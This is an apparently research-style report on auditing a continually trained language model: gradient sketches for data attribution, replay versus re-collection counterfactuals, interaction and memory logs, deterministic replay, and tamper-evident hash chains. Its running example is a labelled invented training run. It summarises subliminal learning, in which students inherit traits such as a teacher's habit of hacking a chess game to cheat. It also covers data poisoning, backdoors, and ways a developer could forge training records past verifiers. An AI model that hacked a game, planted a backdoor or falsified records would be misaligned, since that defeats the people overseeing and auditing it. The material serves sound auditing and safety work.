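A developer can save sketches from an existing training loop. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe software that attaches to the loop and collects a_t and b_t during the normal backward pass. It separates the examples in a batch, works when several GPUs share the training, and can write the results to disk. They warn that a later attribution method can reuse these files only if they contain the kind of gradient it needs, from the right checkpoints.

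The numbers in a sketch are meaningless without a description of how the software computed them. The following record is for the third example in the earlier microbatch, from step 199,418 of the invented training run.

| Item | Invented entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Seed, generator version, 32 by 32 numbers per layer | Nobody can project a test gradient to match |
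| Layers covered | All linear layers, in a listed order; no embeddings | The auditor compares different parts of the model |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, summed over the reply's tokens | Long and short replies may get the wrong relative weight |
| Occurrence | Step 199,418, microbatch 17, slot 3 | The score has no date and no link to a conversation |
| Weight version | State hash after step 199,417 | Nobody can recompute the sketch |
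| Scaling | None; taken before any limit on gradient size; original length 0.83 | The auditor may rescale twice or not at all |
| Number format | 16-bit | The software misreads the file |

A wrong seed is especially dangerous because the software still produces scores. These are random numbers centred on zero, so an auditor could mistake them for evidence that the example had no effect. Most of the entries recorded with a sketch stay the same for the whole run, so the developer needs to store them only once. The occurrence and the gradient's length differ for every sketch.

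The scaling entry matters because the choice of scaling changes the rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared raw, unit-length, Adam-adjusted and curvature-adjusted gradients across seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The overall rankings from these closely related methods agreed only moderately.

The raw gradient is usually the best one to save. Dividing by its recorded length gives the unit-length version at any time. Adam's adjustment divides each weight's entry by a different number, and nobody can do that to a sketch, in which the entries are already mixed together. But because

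(g/√v) · h = g · (h/√v),

an auditor who has v from a nearby checkpoint can divide the test gradient instead and project it afterwards. This covers only a fixed scaling. In the version that Liu and colleagues implement, each example's own gradient also changes v, so the software has to apply that scaling before the projection.

### What a stored sketch cannot be used for

A sketch made with one loss can't be converted into a sketch for another. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, scales each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and the log-odds version doesn't. If a reply has two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.2 and log-odds gradients u₁ and u₂, the cross-entropy sketch contains the projection of 0.01u₁ + 0.8u₂, which isn't enough to work out u₁ + u₂.

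Yu and colleagues show how many relevant documents this can miss. They taught a language model invented functions, such as one that always returns the same value, and mixed in documents that resembled the test questions but gave no answers. In one such test, inner products of whole-document gradients found only 1% of the documents that taught the relevant function. Switching to log-odds on its own raised this to 35%, and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens on its own raised it to 30%. With both changes, the method found all of them. An auditor with only an archive of ordinary sketches, summed over each document, would have been limited to the method that found 1%.

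Storing a separate sketch for each token, along with its probability, would keep both options available but multiply the storage by the number of tokens. The test gradient has no such restriction, because the auditor computes it later. The software of Quirke and colleagues can even handle behaviours with no ready-made loss, by having another model score a set of responses and turning those scores into a gradient.

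To find out what a conversation did to the model on day 200, the auditor has to compute the test gradient (the gradient of the agreement prompts) at the day 200 weights, which requires a checkpoint from around then. Using the day 230 weights would pair gradients from two different versions of the model. Even with matching weights, the score describes only one update, and the auditor can't tell from it whether the effect lasted until day 230.

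An auditor can't check a sketch by looking at it. In practice, any list of k numbers is the sketch of some gradient, so an invented one can look normal. To verify the sketch in the table, the auditor has to replay 417 steps from the start of day 200, run the model on the recorded conversation, project the gradient and compare the results. If the replay is only approximate, the auditor should expect small differences. If the checkpoint or the conversation is gone, the auditor has to trust the developer that the sketch is correct.

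### Saving sketches or recomputing them

Recomputing gradients takes a forward and a backward pass for every example, which is most of the computation needed to train on it. Recomputing them for day 200 alone would take about as much computation as 1,000 training steps, and doing so for the whole year would take roughly as much as another year of training. Saving sketches during training avoids these extra passes and captures each gradient at the exact weights the model had when it trained on the example. However, the developer has to store sketches for 187 million occurrences and choose the loss, layers and sketch length before knowing what anyone will ask.

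Recomputing gradients is better when the investigation has already narrowed to a few days. The auditor can choose a loss that suits the claim, look at individual tokens and use longer sketches. Sketches may not even be needed, because Quirke and colleagues' software can also score full gradients as it computes them and keep only the scores. Keeping only the scores works well for a single claim, but a new question requires another pass through the data. Without replay, the gradients also come from the nearest checkpoint, which can be up to 500 steps away from the weights used in training if checkpoints are saved daily.

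Saving sketches is better than recomputing gradients later when nobody knows when a behaviour began, when many questions are likely, or when the developer may be unable to run the old software again. Sketches also remain after the training text is deleted. However, gradients can reveal private text, so a request to delete a conversation may also cover its sketch.

The hypothetical developer could use both approaches. Short, raw sketches of every occurrence would let an auditor search the whole year for suspicious groups. If the auditor found such a group on day 200, they could recompute that day's gradients with a better loss, select the 4,000 occurrences, and test them with two replays. The auditor would not examine a group that the short sketches missed, so the developer should first try the sketches on planted examples whose effect it has measured by retraining a small model.

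## Recording data that the model helped to produce

In the invented training run, training on day 200 changed the model that users talked to on day 201, and later training used their answers and ratings. The 4,000 occurrences could therefore have affected the day 230 checkpoint through these conversations. A replay leaves out this effect because the claim about day 200 holds the conversations of days 201 to 230 fixed.

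### Holding the later data fixed or collecting it again

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two counterfactuals. Both give the disputed interaction zero weight and leave everything before it unchanged. Let h be the real history up to and including that interaction, c the data that came afterwards, and F the measured behaviour. Real training on h and c ends with weights θ(h, c), and training that gives the disputed interaction zero weight ends with θ′(h, c). Replay keeps the later data as they arrived:

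replay effect = F(θ′(h, c)) − F(θ(h, c)).

Re-collection lets the altered model gather new data. Chance plays a part in what it gathers, so the formula compares averages over every possible c:

re-collection effect = Σ Q′(c) F(θ′(h, c)) − Σ Q(c) F(θ(h, c)).

Q(c) is the probability that c follows h in the real run, and Q′(c) is its probability when the altered model collects the data. If the later data do not depend on the model, Q′ equals Q and the re-collection effect is the average replay effect.

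Rege's example is a two-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Suppose machine A always pays and machine B pays 95% of the time. The learner has a single weight, the probability p of choosing A. A payment from A adds η/p to the log-odds of p, a payment from B subtracts η/(1 − p), and a round without payment leaves them unchanged.

The learner starts with p = 1/4. In round 1 it chooses A and receives a reward. With a learning rate of about 0.27, this raises p to 1/2. If training gives round 1 zero weight, p stays at 1/4. The table shows the possible outcomes of round 2 with a learning rate of 2, calculated from Rege's update rule.

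| Round 2 | Chance in the real run | Chance with zero weight on round 1 | Final p in the real run | Final p with zero weight on round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| B pays | 0.475 | 0.7125 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| B does not pay | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The final p averages 0.512 in the real run. Replay, which combines the real chances with the last column, gives an average about 0.004 higher, so by this measure round 1 slightly reduced the learner's preference for A. Re-collection, which uses the altered chances, gives an average of 0.275, so by this measure round 1 raised the final preference by 0.237.

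The signs differ because of what happens in round 2. Given the same payment, a learner that starts the round at 1/4 ends slightly higher than one that starts at 1/2, because the update divides by the probability of the choice. But that learner chooses A only half as often, and a payment from B then leaves it almost certain to keep choosing B. (In his main text, Rege explains the reversal with a learner that receives no reward. Under his own update rule such a round has no effect, and his proof uses the rewarded choice described here.)

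These learning rates are far larger than any used to train language models. Rege proves that, for small steps and with p kept away from 0 and 1, the gap between the two measures shrinks with the square of the learning rate. But at a constant learning rate, his bound also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so it guarantees little over months of training.

### What replay leaves out

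The re-collection effect equals the average replay effect plus

Σ [Q′(c) − Q(c)] F(θ′(h, c)).

Replay can supply F(θ′(h, c)) for any data the auditor tries, but not Q′. Rege proves that the auditor can't determine Q′ even if they know the real probability of every continuation and the replay result for each one.

His proof can be restated with two hypothetical groups of users. Suppose the final behaviour depends only on whether the next message is flattering, and that with the real model half of the messages are flattering in both groups. If training had ignored the disputed interaction, the share would have fallen to 12% in one group and risen to 88% in the other. Every replay shows zero effect, because the message determines the outcome and replay holds it fixed. The re-collection effects are −0.38 and +0.38. Data gathered with the real model look the same for both groups, so no analysis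 of those data can distinguish the groups.

A developer can learn something about Q′ by randomly assigning users to two model versions and comparing the data collected from each group. Both versions have to be served while the data is being collected, and the log has to record which version each user got.

### Reweighting the recorded data

Rege also shows that recorded data are enough when four conditions hold. First, the model affects later data only through its own choices. The situations it meets and the rewards it gets can depend on everything that has already happened, but not directly on its weights. Second, the auditor knows the update rule and the probability of each recorded choice under both the real and the altered model. Third, the real model could have produced any sequence of data that the altered model could produce, a condition called overlap. Fourth, the auditor can calculate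 the measured behaviour from the weights and the recorded data.

The auditor can then multiply each recorded continuation by

W(c) = Π π′ₛ(aₛ | xₛ) / πₛ(aₛ | xₛ),

where the product runs over the later rounds s. Here xₛ is the situation in round s, aₛ is the recorded choice, and πₛ and π′ₛ are its probabilities under the real and altered models. The probabilities of situations and rewards cancel because they are the same for both models. This gives

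Σ Q′(c) F(θ′(h, c)) = Σ Q(c) W(c) F(θ′(h, c)).

In the bandit, W is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 if the learner chose A in round 2 and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 if it chose B. Applying these weights to the real chances gives 0.275, the same answer as re-collection.

The formula is exact for an average over many continuations, but a developer has only one. The estimate from a single round 2 would be 0.50, 0.03 or 0.38, depending on what happened in that round.

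Long sequences make this much worse because W is a product. If the ratios are independent, average 1 and each have variance s², the product of N of them has variance

(1 + s²)ᴺ − 1.

Suppose the altered model's probability for each token typically differs by 1%. Over a reply of 100 tokens, the ratio typically differs from 1 by about 10%, so s² is 0.01. The product of these ratios has a variance of 1.7 after 100 replies and about 21,000 after 1,000. A few continuations then have enormous weights, and nearly all the others have almost no influence. Reweighting even a day of the invented model's data as one sequence therefore won't work.

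### How far this carries over to language models

For a chatbot, each choice is a whole reply, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The first condition is plausible within a conversation, because the user sees the reply but not the weights. It can also hold for users who come back because they liked an earlier reply, as long as the log includes that reply, whether or not the developer trained on it.

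The condition fails if the weights affect the data in some other way. For example, the grader, the model that assigns rewards, may start from the current model's weights, or a sampler may pick conversations on which the current model has high loss. Rege proves that if situations or rewards depend on the weights in an unknown way, knowing the update rule and choice probabilities isn't enough to recover the re-collection effect. Saving every version of the grader and the sampler at least lets an auditor examine the dependence.

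Sampling settings can eliminate overlap. If the software always picks the most probable token, the real model can give only one reply to each prompt, and the data contain nothing about any other reply the altered model might have given. Excluding improbable tokens causes a milder version of the same problem.

An auditor of the invented model therefore cannot expect to calculate the full re-collection effect on day 230. Estimating the ratings that the altered model would have received on day 201 is more manageable. If conversations on the same day do not affect one another, the auditor can reweight each one separately and average over thousands of short products. Rege defines a similar series of intermediate targets, in which the altered model influences the data for a limited number of rounds and the real model's probabilities govern the rest. The error comes from leaving out the altered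 model's influence on later data.

### What to log at each interaction

The following entries describe one conversation that the invented model used for training on day 200.

| Field | Invented entry | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | State hash for the end of day 199; served to a random half of users | Identifies the model that wrote the reply and allows comparison between versions |
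| Prompt and context | All tokens in order, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and retrieved text | The user's message alone does not determine the reply |
| Token probabilities | One number per reply token, after applying the sampling settings | Supplies the denominators for reweighting |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; no excluded tokens; seed | Shows whether other replies were possible |
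| Tool outputs | Returned text, time and tool version for each call | The same search may return something else tomorrow |
| Grader | Version 14; score 0.62; grading instructions | A later grader may score the reply differently |
| Feedback | Thumbs up, 40 minutes after the reply | Shows whether the rating arrived before training used the conversation |
| Selection | Rule version 8; accepted; chance of selection 10% | Allows correction for conversations that training rarely used |

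The software should record the selection field for rejected conversations too, and it should log cases in which the model produced nothing. Cursor's Tab model, for example, may make no suggestion, and that choice has a probability like any other.

Stored token probabilities take up little space. At 4 bytes per token, 512,000 replies of 300 tokens need about 0.6 GB a day, compared with 96 GB for one full checkpoint. An auditor could recompute the probabilities from the checkpoint, but the software that serves users may round differently from the software that trains the model, so the recomputed values may not match the stored ones that produced the reply.

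Sampling settings can also change an analysis's conclusion. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained small agents on two control tasks, extracted rules from their logged actions, and combined the rules of eight agents. On one task, following the most confident rule did worse than picking among the agents' rules at random. The logged actions had been randomly sampled, but the test used each agent's most probable action. When Liu rebuilt the rules from the most probable actions, following the most confident rule did better than picking at random.

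Liu also warns that re-running recorded interactions only verifies the record of those interactions. It does not recover the weights over time, the optimizer state, the gradients or the state of the random number generators. The interaction log therefore has to reference the training log, so that an auditor can find each training step that used a given conversation.

### When the text does not show where it came from

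Subliminal learning suggests that the model version is worth recording even when the log already contains the full text. In this effect, a model can pick up a trait, such as an obsession with cats, from number sequences generated by a model that has it. In experiments first reported in 2025, Cloud and colleagues trained a "student" model on filtered text from a "teacher" with the trait and compared it with a control student fine-tuned on text from a model without the trait.

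*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment and confirmed the effect. In one case, the student of a Trump-favouring teacher named Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Yet a simple classifier could barely tell a teacher's number sequences from the control's, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance. The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and Qwen became less likely to name some of the animals its teachers favoured.

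Part of the signal can lie in small differences in frequency that can't be seen in any single sequence. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. These draws kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models with 160 million weights, and 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models.

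More consequential traits can pass in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, report the following results.

| What the teacher had | What the student trained on | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at counting letters | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before fine-tuning |
| A habit of answering in French when the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | French in 23.5% of such answers | 0.0% with male names |
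| A tendency to cheat at chess by hacking the game | Number sequences | Tried to hack in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before fine-tuning |

For letter counting, a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts stayed at 26.6%, so ordinary fine-tuning does not explain the gain. The students always did worse than their teachers, and the results depended on the set-up. In a further test, students learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network only when they trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens. Students trained on the text alone learned the answer format but not the task. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that training on a teacher's probabilities can preserve more hidden behaviour than training on its text. A developer should therefore record whether the training used the teacher's probabilities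 or only its text.

A model can pass on a trait through text that another model wrote. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next token. The student picked up the teacher's preference for an animal, although the researchers had screened the text for mentions of that animal. The log therefore has to identify any model that supplied token probabilities for the text, as well as the model that wrote it.

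Transfer depends on how closely the two models are related. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students with many different settings and counted how often a student showed the trait more strongly than every control. When teacher and student came from the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median rise was 35 percentage points. With different initial weights and a different data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Successive versions of a continually trained model are closely related, so they resemble the case with the strongest transfer.

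Version labels matter if a developer undoes an update. Suppose the invented developer finds a fault on day 210, goes back to the day 199 checkpoint and resumes training on the conversations collected since. The faulty versions wrote half of those conversations, and some could reintroduce the fault without any visible sign. With version labels, the developer can leave them out. None of these experiments tested daily training on real conversations, so this is a precaution against a failure that has not been established.

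Researchers still disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that it disappears when fine-tuning changes all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it in a 160-million-weight model fine-tuned that way. *LoRA Artifact* also found that transfer depended heavily on the prompt. One student fine-tuned with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. An auditor who doesn't know which system prompt the training used could easily miss the trait. Testing only for the teacher's trait can also fail, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes takes on a related trait more strongly.

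If nobody recorded which model produced the training data, an investigator can try to infer it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that recovered a teacher's trait by searching for a prompt that explains the training data. Its own method identifies traits from the change in the student's weights. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare grammatical patterns in the outputs of a student and several possible teachers. Their method picked the right teacher for all twelve models they tested, even after other groups had trained those models further. But the investigator has to supply the list of candidates, and Jang, Kim and colleagues warn that successive releases of one model may be too similar to separate. Yesterday's and today's versions of a continually trained model are more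 similar still, so this method is unlikely to recover a version label that the developer failed to save.

### Memory that changes behaviour without training

Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to later prompts. A note can change the assistant's behaviour without changing any weights. Suppose that on day 205 the invented model saves the note "prefers not to be corrected", and the next day it agrees with that user's mistake. The 500 fixed prompts in the attribution claim contain no notes, so they would not reproduce the problem. To test the note's effect, an auditor runs the same model version on the recorded prompt with and without the note, several times each if the software samples replies at random.

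The developer needs a history of changes to the memory and a record of what each reply used from it. Its current contents are not enough, because the assistant or the user may have rewritten a note since the reply.

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| The assistant writes a note | Text, time, model version, the conversation that prompted it, token probabilities |
| Someone edits or deletes a note | Old and new versions, time, and whether the user, the assistant or an automatic rule made the change |
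| The software adds notes to a prompt | Version and order of each note, version of the search software, final position in the prompt |

Notes also extend the feedback loop. Training on day 200 may have made the model more likely to write that note, the note shaped the user's next conversation, and that conversation may have entered the training data. Rege says his framework can cover learners that store and reuse past experience if their state includes the stored contents as well as the weights. For an assistant with memory, that means recording note changes and weight updates in one sequence, so that an auditor can reconstruct the notes and weights as they stood at any moment.

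The auditor can then test the effect of the training data by changing the weights while keeping the recorded notes, or test the effect of the memory by changing the notes while keeping the weights. Letting the altered model write its own notes is a form of re-collection and has the same difficulties. If a separate program writes the notes, the developer has to log its version too, because an update to that program can change behaviour even when no training took place.

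## Replaying recorded steps and detecting false records

The developer makes all the records described so far, and a developer under investigation may have made mistakes or have something to hide. An auditor can test the records by replaying some of the steps, but replaying even an accurate record can produce different weights, so a mismatch alone does not show that a record is false.

### Why an honest replay can differ

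A float32 number holds about seven decimal digits. The hardware rounds almost every sum to fit, so the total can depend on which numbers it adds first. Above 16,777,216, for example, the format can represent only even whole numbers:

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the first line, each addition of 1 gives a sum halfway between two representable numbers, which rounds back down to the large number. In the second, adding the two 1s first gives 2, which can be added to the large number exactly.

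Training adds up long lists of numbers in every matrix multiplication, in the loss, and in the gradients that GPUs send one another. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different GPU models split it differently. Donaghy and colleagues used a library called RepOps to remove differences like these when they trained OPEN-1B at the company Gensyn. The table lists the main differences.

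| Operation | What varies between machines | Rule in OPEN-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Long sums | Order of addition | One fixed order on all hardware |
| a × b + c | Some instructions round once, others after each operation | Always round twice |
| Numbers extremely close to zero | Apple GPUs turn them into zero; other processors keep them by default | Always turn them into zero |
| Random draws | The same seed gives different numbers on different platforms | Calculate each draw from the seed and its position |
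| Averages | Ordinary processors divide; NVIDIA GPUs multiply by the reciprocal | Always multiply by the reciprocal |
| Adding gradients across GPUs | The order depends on the number of GPUs and the communication method | One fixed order |

Under the position rule, each random draw depends only on the seed and the draw's position. Draw number 5,000 is therefore the same however many lanes or GPUs share the work.

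Most machine learning frameworks offer a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. Reproducibility across hardware is a stronger property that also requires a different GPU model or a CPU to return exactly the same bits. Abdullah X's exact matches on single GPUs establish only the weaker property, which is enough for a developer who keeps the same machines and software. But an outside auditor may have different hardware, and the developer may have replaced its own before an investigation starts.

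### Replaying a cluster's step on one machine

OPEN-1B trained on six servers with eight H100 GPUs each. For most of the run, every GPU processed six microbatches per step, or 288 across the cluster. Gensyn's audit software repeats such a step on one device by doing the work of the 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It runs the first GPU's six microbatches and adds up their gradients.
2. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in that server, adding each result to a running sum in a fixed order.
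3. It repeats this for the other servers and combines the six sums in the pairs that the cluster used. Servers 1 and 2 form a pair, as do 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. The software adds the first two pairs together and then adds the third.
4. It averages the result, applies the AdamW update and compares the new state with the recorded hash.

The software stores partial sums on disk when they aren't in use, so the device never has to hold the gradients of all 48 GPUs in memory at once. It supports NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs.

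Gensyn released the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash of the weights, optimizer state, gradients and data at every step. To check step 40,037, an auditor loads the checkpoint from step 40,000 and replays training from there. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds. At the same speed per GPU, a single H100 would need about 22 minutes for one step and 37 hours for 100.

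Checking the whole run on one H100 would take more than three years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many people check different steps. The starting state of each stretch must match the hash at the end of the previous one, which lets the separate checks together verify the whole run. If a stretch is missing, checking the others cannot verify the whole run.

The training speeds below, in tokens per second, show what this costs.

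| Software and number format | One server | Six servers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

The 8-bit version of RepOps used for OPEN-1B was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than standard PyTorch, not counting hashing. This comparison understates the slowdown from RepOps, because 8-bit arithmetic is faster. With both in 16-bit arithmetic, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on one server and 8.8 times slower on six. OPEN-1B took 27.8 days to train, and would have taken about four at the PyTorch speed in the table. The lower precision also changed the model, and by the end of training its loss differed by about 0.2 nats from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version with the same architecture and recipe.

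Hashing added about 6 seconds to every step, regardless of the number of servers. This was 5% of the time on one server and 21% on six, where the training itself was faster. Much of the delay came from copying the state out of the GPUs, and Gensyn plans to calculate the hashes on the GPUs instead.

If the invented model's 1,000 daily steps take the whole day, a fivefold slowdown would leave time for only 200. The developer would need about five times as many machines to keep up with its users' conversations. Saving a 96 GB checkpoint every 100 steps, as often as Gensyn did, would also take 350 TB a year. It would be cheaper to make training deterministic on the hardware the developer already has, keep some of that hardware for audits, and hash the state at each checkpoint. A failed replay would then show which two checkpoints the first mismatch falls between, but not the exact step.

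RepOps is proprietary, and Gensyn has a commercial interest in showing that auditable training needs such a library. Donaghy and colleagues describe how outsiders can audit the run but report no results from outside audits. The cluster and the replay also use the same library, so a fault in one of its operations could produce the same error in both, and the hashes would still match. An independent program that follows the same rounding rules would be a stronger check.

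### Accepting a small difference

Gensyn's approach suits a developer who can design the whole training system around it. *OVIG* (2026) describes bitwise replay as difficult to deploy on mixed hardware with heavily optimized software, and proposes a check that allows for ordinary numerical variation. Such checks work best over short stretches, because two runs of a few steps from the same state on the same batches should nearly agree, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out.

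Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the best-known scheme of this kind. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and the list of examples used between them. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the first of each pair, and accepts the record if

distance(recorded checkpoint, replayed checkpoint) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. Only the logging is new, so the developer doesn't have to change the model or the training method.

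Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who trained a model. A thief may have the final weights but not the training steps that led to them. According to their analysis, reconstructing a plausible sequence of steps from the final weights should take at least as much computation as training, so a thief would save no computation by forging a record. In an attribution dispute, the adversary is instead the developer, who did train the model, has every checkpoint, and might willingly do extra computation to hide what was in the data.

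Later papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), describe ways to forge these records. Some attacks choose starting weights that look random but lie close to the final model. Others add noise to training examples, or rearrange them, so that the gradients move the weights wherever the forger wants. The tolerance helps the forger because the false path only has to end near each recorded checkpoint. Suppose honest replays of a stretch end up to 2% apart and the verifier sets ε at 3%. A forged stretch that ends 1% away from the checkpoint would pass, and would match it more closely than some honest replays do.

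*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) tested a revised scheme against several attacks. The only one that passed was partial cheating, in which the attacker trained some stages honestly and faked others. Checking 50 of 1,000 epochs took 6.1% of the training time. These results support using the scheme against someone who wants to avoid the cost of training, but an auditor of the invented claim is more worried about a developer who trained every step and concealed part of the data.

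### Checking which data a model used

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address that problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They assume that the developer gives a trusted verifier the data, code and checkpoints, and they combine replay with two defences that need less computation.

One defence ties the order of the data to its contents. The developer hashes every example, joins the hashes with a chosen random number, and hashes the result to get the seed for the starting weights and the data order. Changing a single character in one example gives a new seed and a completely different order. A forger can't design an example to push the weights in a particular direction, because any edit to the example also changes when training uses it and what the weights are by then.

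Choi and colleagues say that the method also works when data arrive in large batches, with a new seed for each batch. The invented developer could calculate each day's seed from the list of conversations it closes at 4 a.m. The protocol excludes online and reinforcement learning, where the data are not known in advance. It would not cover a training loop that generates new responses between steps, even if the loop also received a new list every morning.

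The other defence uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For each training text, the verifier calculates

average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text.

In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, this number was usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the text, and then declined. A false checkpoint should lack this pattern. Testing 1% of the texts takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any replay.

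The same test can estimate how much of the recorded data the developer skipped. The verifier measures how far each text's number jumps from one checkpoint to the next and finds the range that contains the lowest tenth of jumps among held-out texts. Texts that the developer listed but never used should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall in that range. If only 4% of all the listed texts do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of them, and possibly none.

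Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and simulated several kinds of false record.

| False record | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| Two training runs joined and presented as one | A large jump in the weights; the later model showed no memory of the data before the join |
| Made-up checkpoints that lead smoothly from one model to another | No sign that these checkpoints had learned the listed data |
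| 50% more text of the same type, or 5% of undeclared computer code, in one stretch | A larger weight change than in other stretches; replay ended too far from the recorded checkpoint |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of the listed data skipped in one stretch | Too many listed texts behaved like held-out ones |

The memory test missed the added data because the verifier can't test undisclosed texts. The unusual weight change showed which stretch of training to replay, but a developer could hide that change by also skipping some listed data. Replay still found the additions, using a tolerance based on how much repeated honest runs differed.

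These additions were large. Each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was roughly 25 million. In the invented run, 5% of a day's data is 25,600 conversations, over six times the 4,000 in the disputed claim. Choi and colleagues say that their method does not catch small additions, including those that might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The memory effect also seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. Continual training often uses low rates, so the invented developer should test the effect on its own model before relying on it.

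The verifier needs hardware that can repeat the chosen stretches of training closely enough, and may not be able to get it if the developer's cluster is unusual. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a selected stretch itself and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier then selects a shorter stretch within it, and they continue until the stretch is short enough for the verifier to replay.

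### How many steps to check

Checking a small random sample of steps costs little, but it will probably miss a rare alteration. Suppose a developer secretly changes one of the 1,000 steps on day 200, and an auditor replays 10 steps chosen at random. The chance of including the altered step is

10/1,000 = 1%.

With k altered steps among N and m checks, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − k, m)/C(N, m),

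where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps from N. The table applies this to one day of the invented training.

| Altered steps out of 1,000 | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 950 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 258 |
| 100 | 65.3% | 29 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 5 |

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses random checks of this kind. A protected part of the computer recalculates the gradients for a few steps and stops training if they differ too much from the original ones. The paper claims only that the method will probably catch someone who deviates repeatedly. The numbers in the table also apply only if a check always detects an altered step. If the tolerance is so wide that half the altered steps pass, ten checks have only a 0.5% chance of detecting a single altered step.

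A single step can matter because an attacker may need very little data. Donaghy and colleagues cite Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the model grows. If 200 poisoned conversations were enough for the invented model, they would fit into one step of 512 examples. An attack might need several exposures to work, but a developer who spread the conversations over ten steps would still have a 90% chance of escaping ten random checks.

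For the invented attribution claim, the auditor doesn't need to sample, because the replay with nothing removed covers the whole period between the two checkpoints. If training is bitwise reproducible and the final hash matches, the recorded inputs lead from the first checkpoint to the second, though this does not rule out an undisclosed change before day 200. Random checks are more useful for routine supervision, when nobody yet knows which period will matter.

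The auditor must wait until the developer can no longer change the record before choosing which steps to replay. If the developer knows the choice in advance, it can train those steps honestly and cheat on the others. If it can still change the record after the choice is made, it can correct the selected steps before handing them over.

### Preventing later changes to the records

A hash chain links the records in order. Let r_t be the record for day t, ∘ the operation of joining two pieces of data, and H a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. The chain value for the day is

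c_t = H(c_{t−1} ∘ r_t).

Changing one entry for day 200 changes c_200 and every later value. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different record that gives the same SHA-256 hash. But the chain alone gives little protection against the developer, who can edit day 200 and recalculate the rest of the year's chain in moments.

| Protection | What it establishes | What the developer can still do |
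|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Nobody changed an entry without changing all later values | Rewrite the entry and recalculate the chain |
| Digital signature | Someone with the developer's signing key approved the record | Sign a rewritten record |
| Deposit of the latest chain value with an outside party | The whole chain existed in this form by the date of deposit | Put false information in the record before depositing it |

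The hypothetical developer could send each day's chain value to an auditor, a regulator, or both. A SHA-256 value takes 32 bytes, so a year of daily values would take less than 12 kB. The recipient has to record when each value arrived and keep the developer from replacing it. Using two recipients guards against one of them losing the values or agreeing to change them.

If the developer deposits the fingerprint of the 4 a.m. list before training starts, it can't replace a conversation after seeing what the model learned. A second deposit after the day's last step should cover the training log, the list of rejected conversations and the state hash. The developer can rewrite the day's log until it makes this second deposit. After that, the auditor can draw the steps to check.

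C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* offers a format for part of this. C2PA is a standard for attaching signed information about origin to images, video and other files. The guidance recommends that each training checkpoint have its own signed record, listing the previous checkpoint and the dataset used next. Applied daily, this would give the invented model a chain of 365 records. A valid signature shows that the developer made the record and that nobody has altered it since. An auditor still has to replay the training between two checkpoints to find out whether the listed data turns one into the next.

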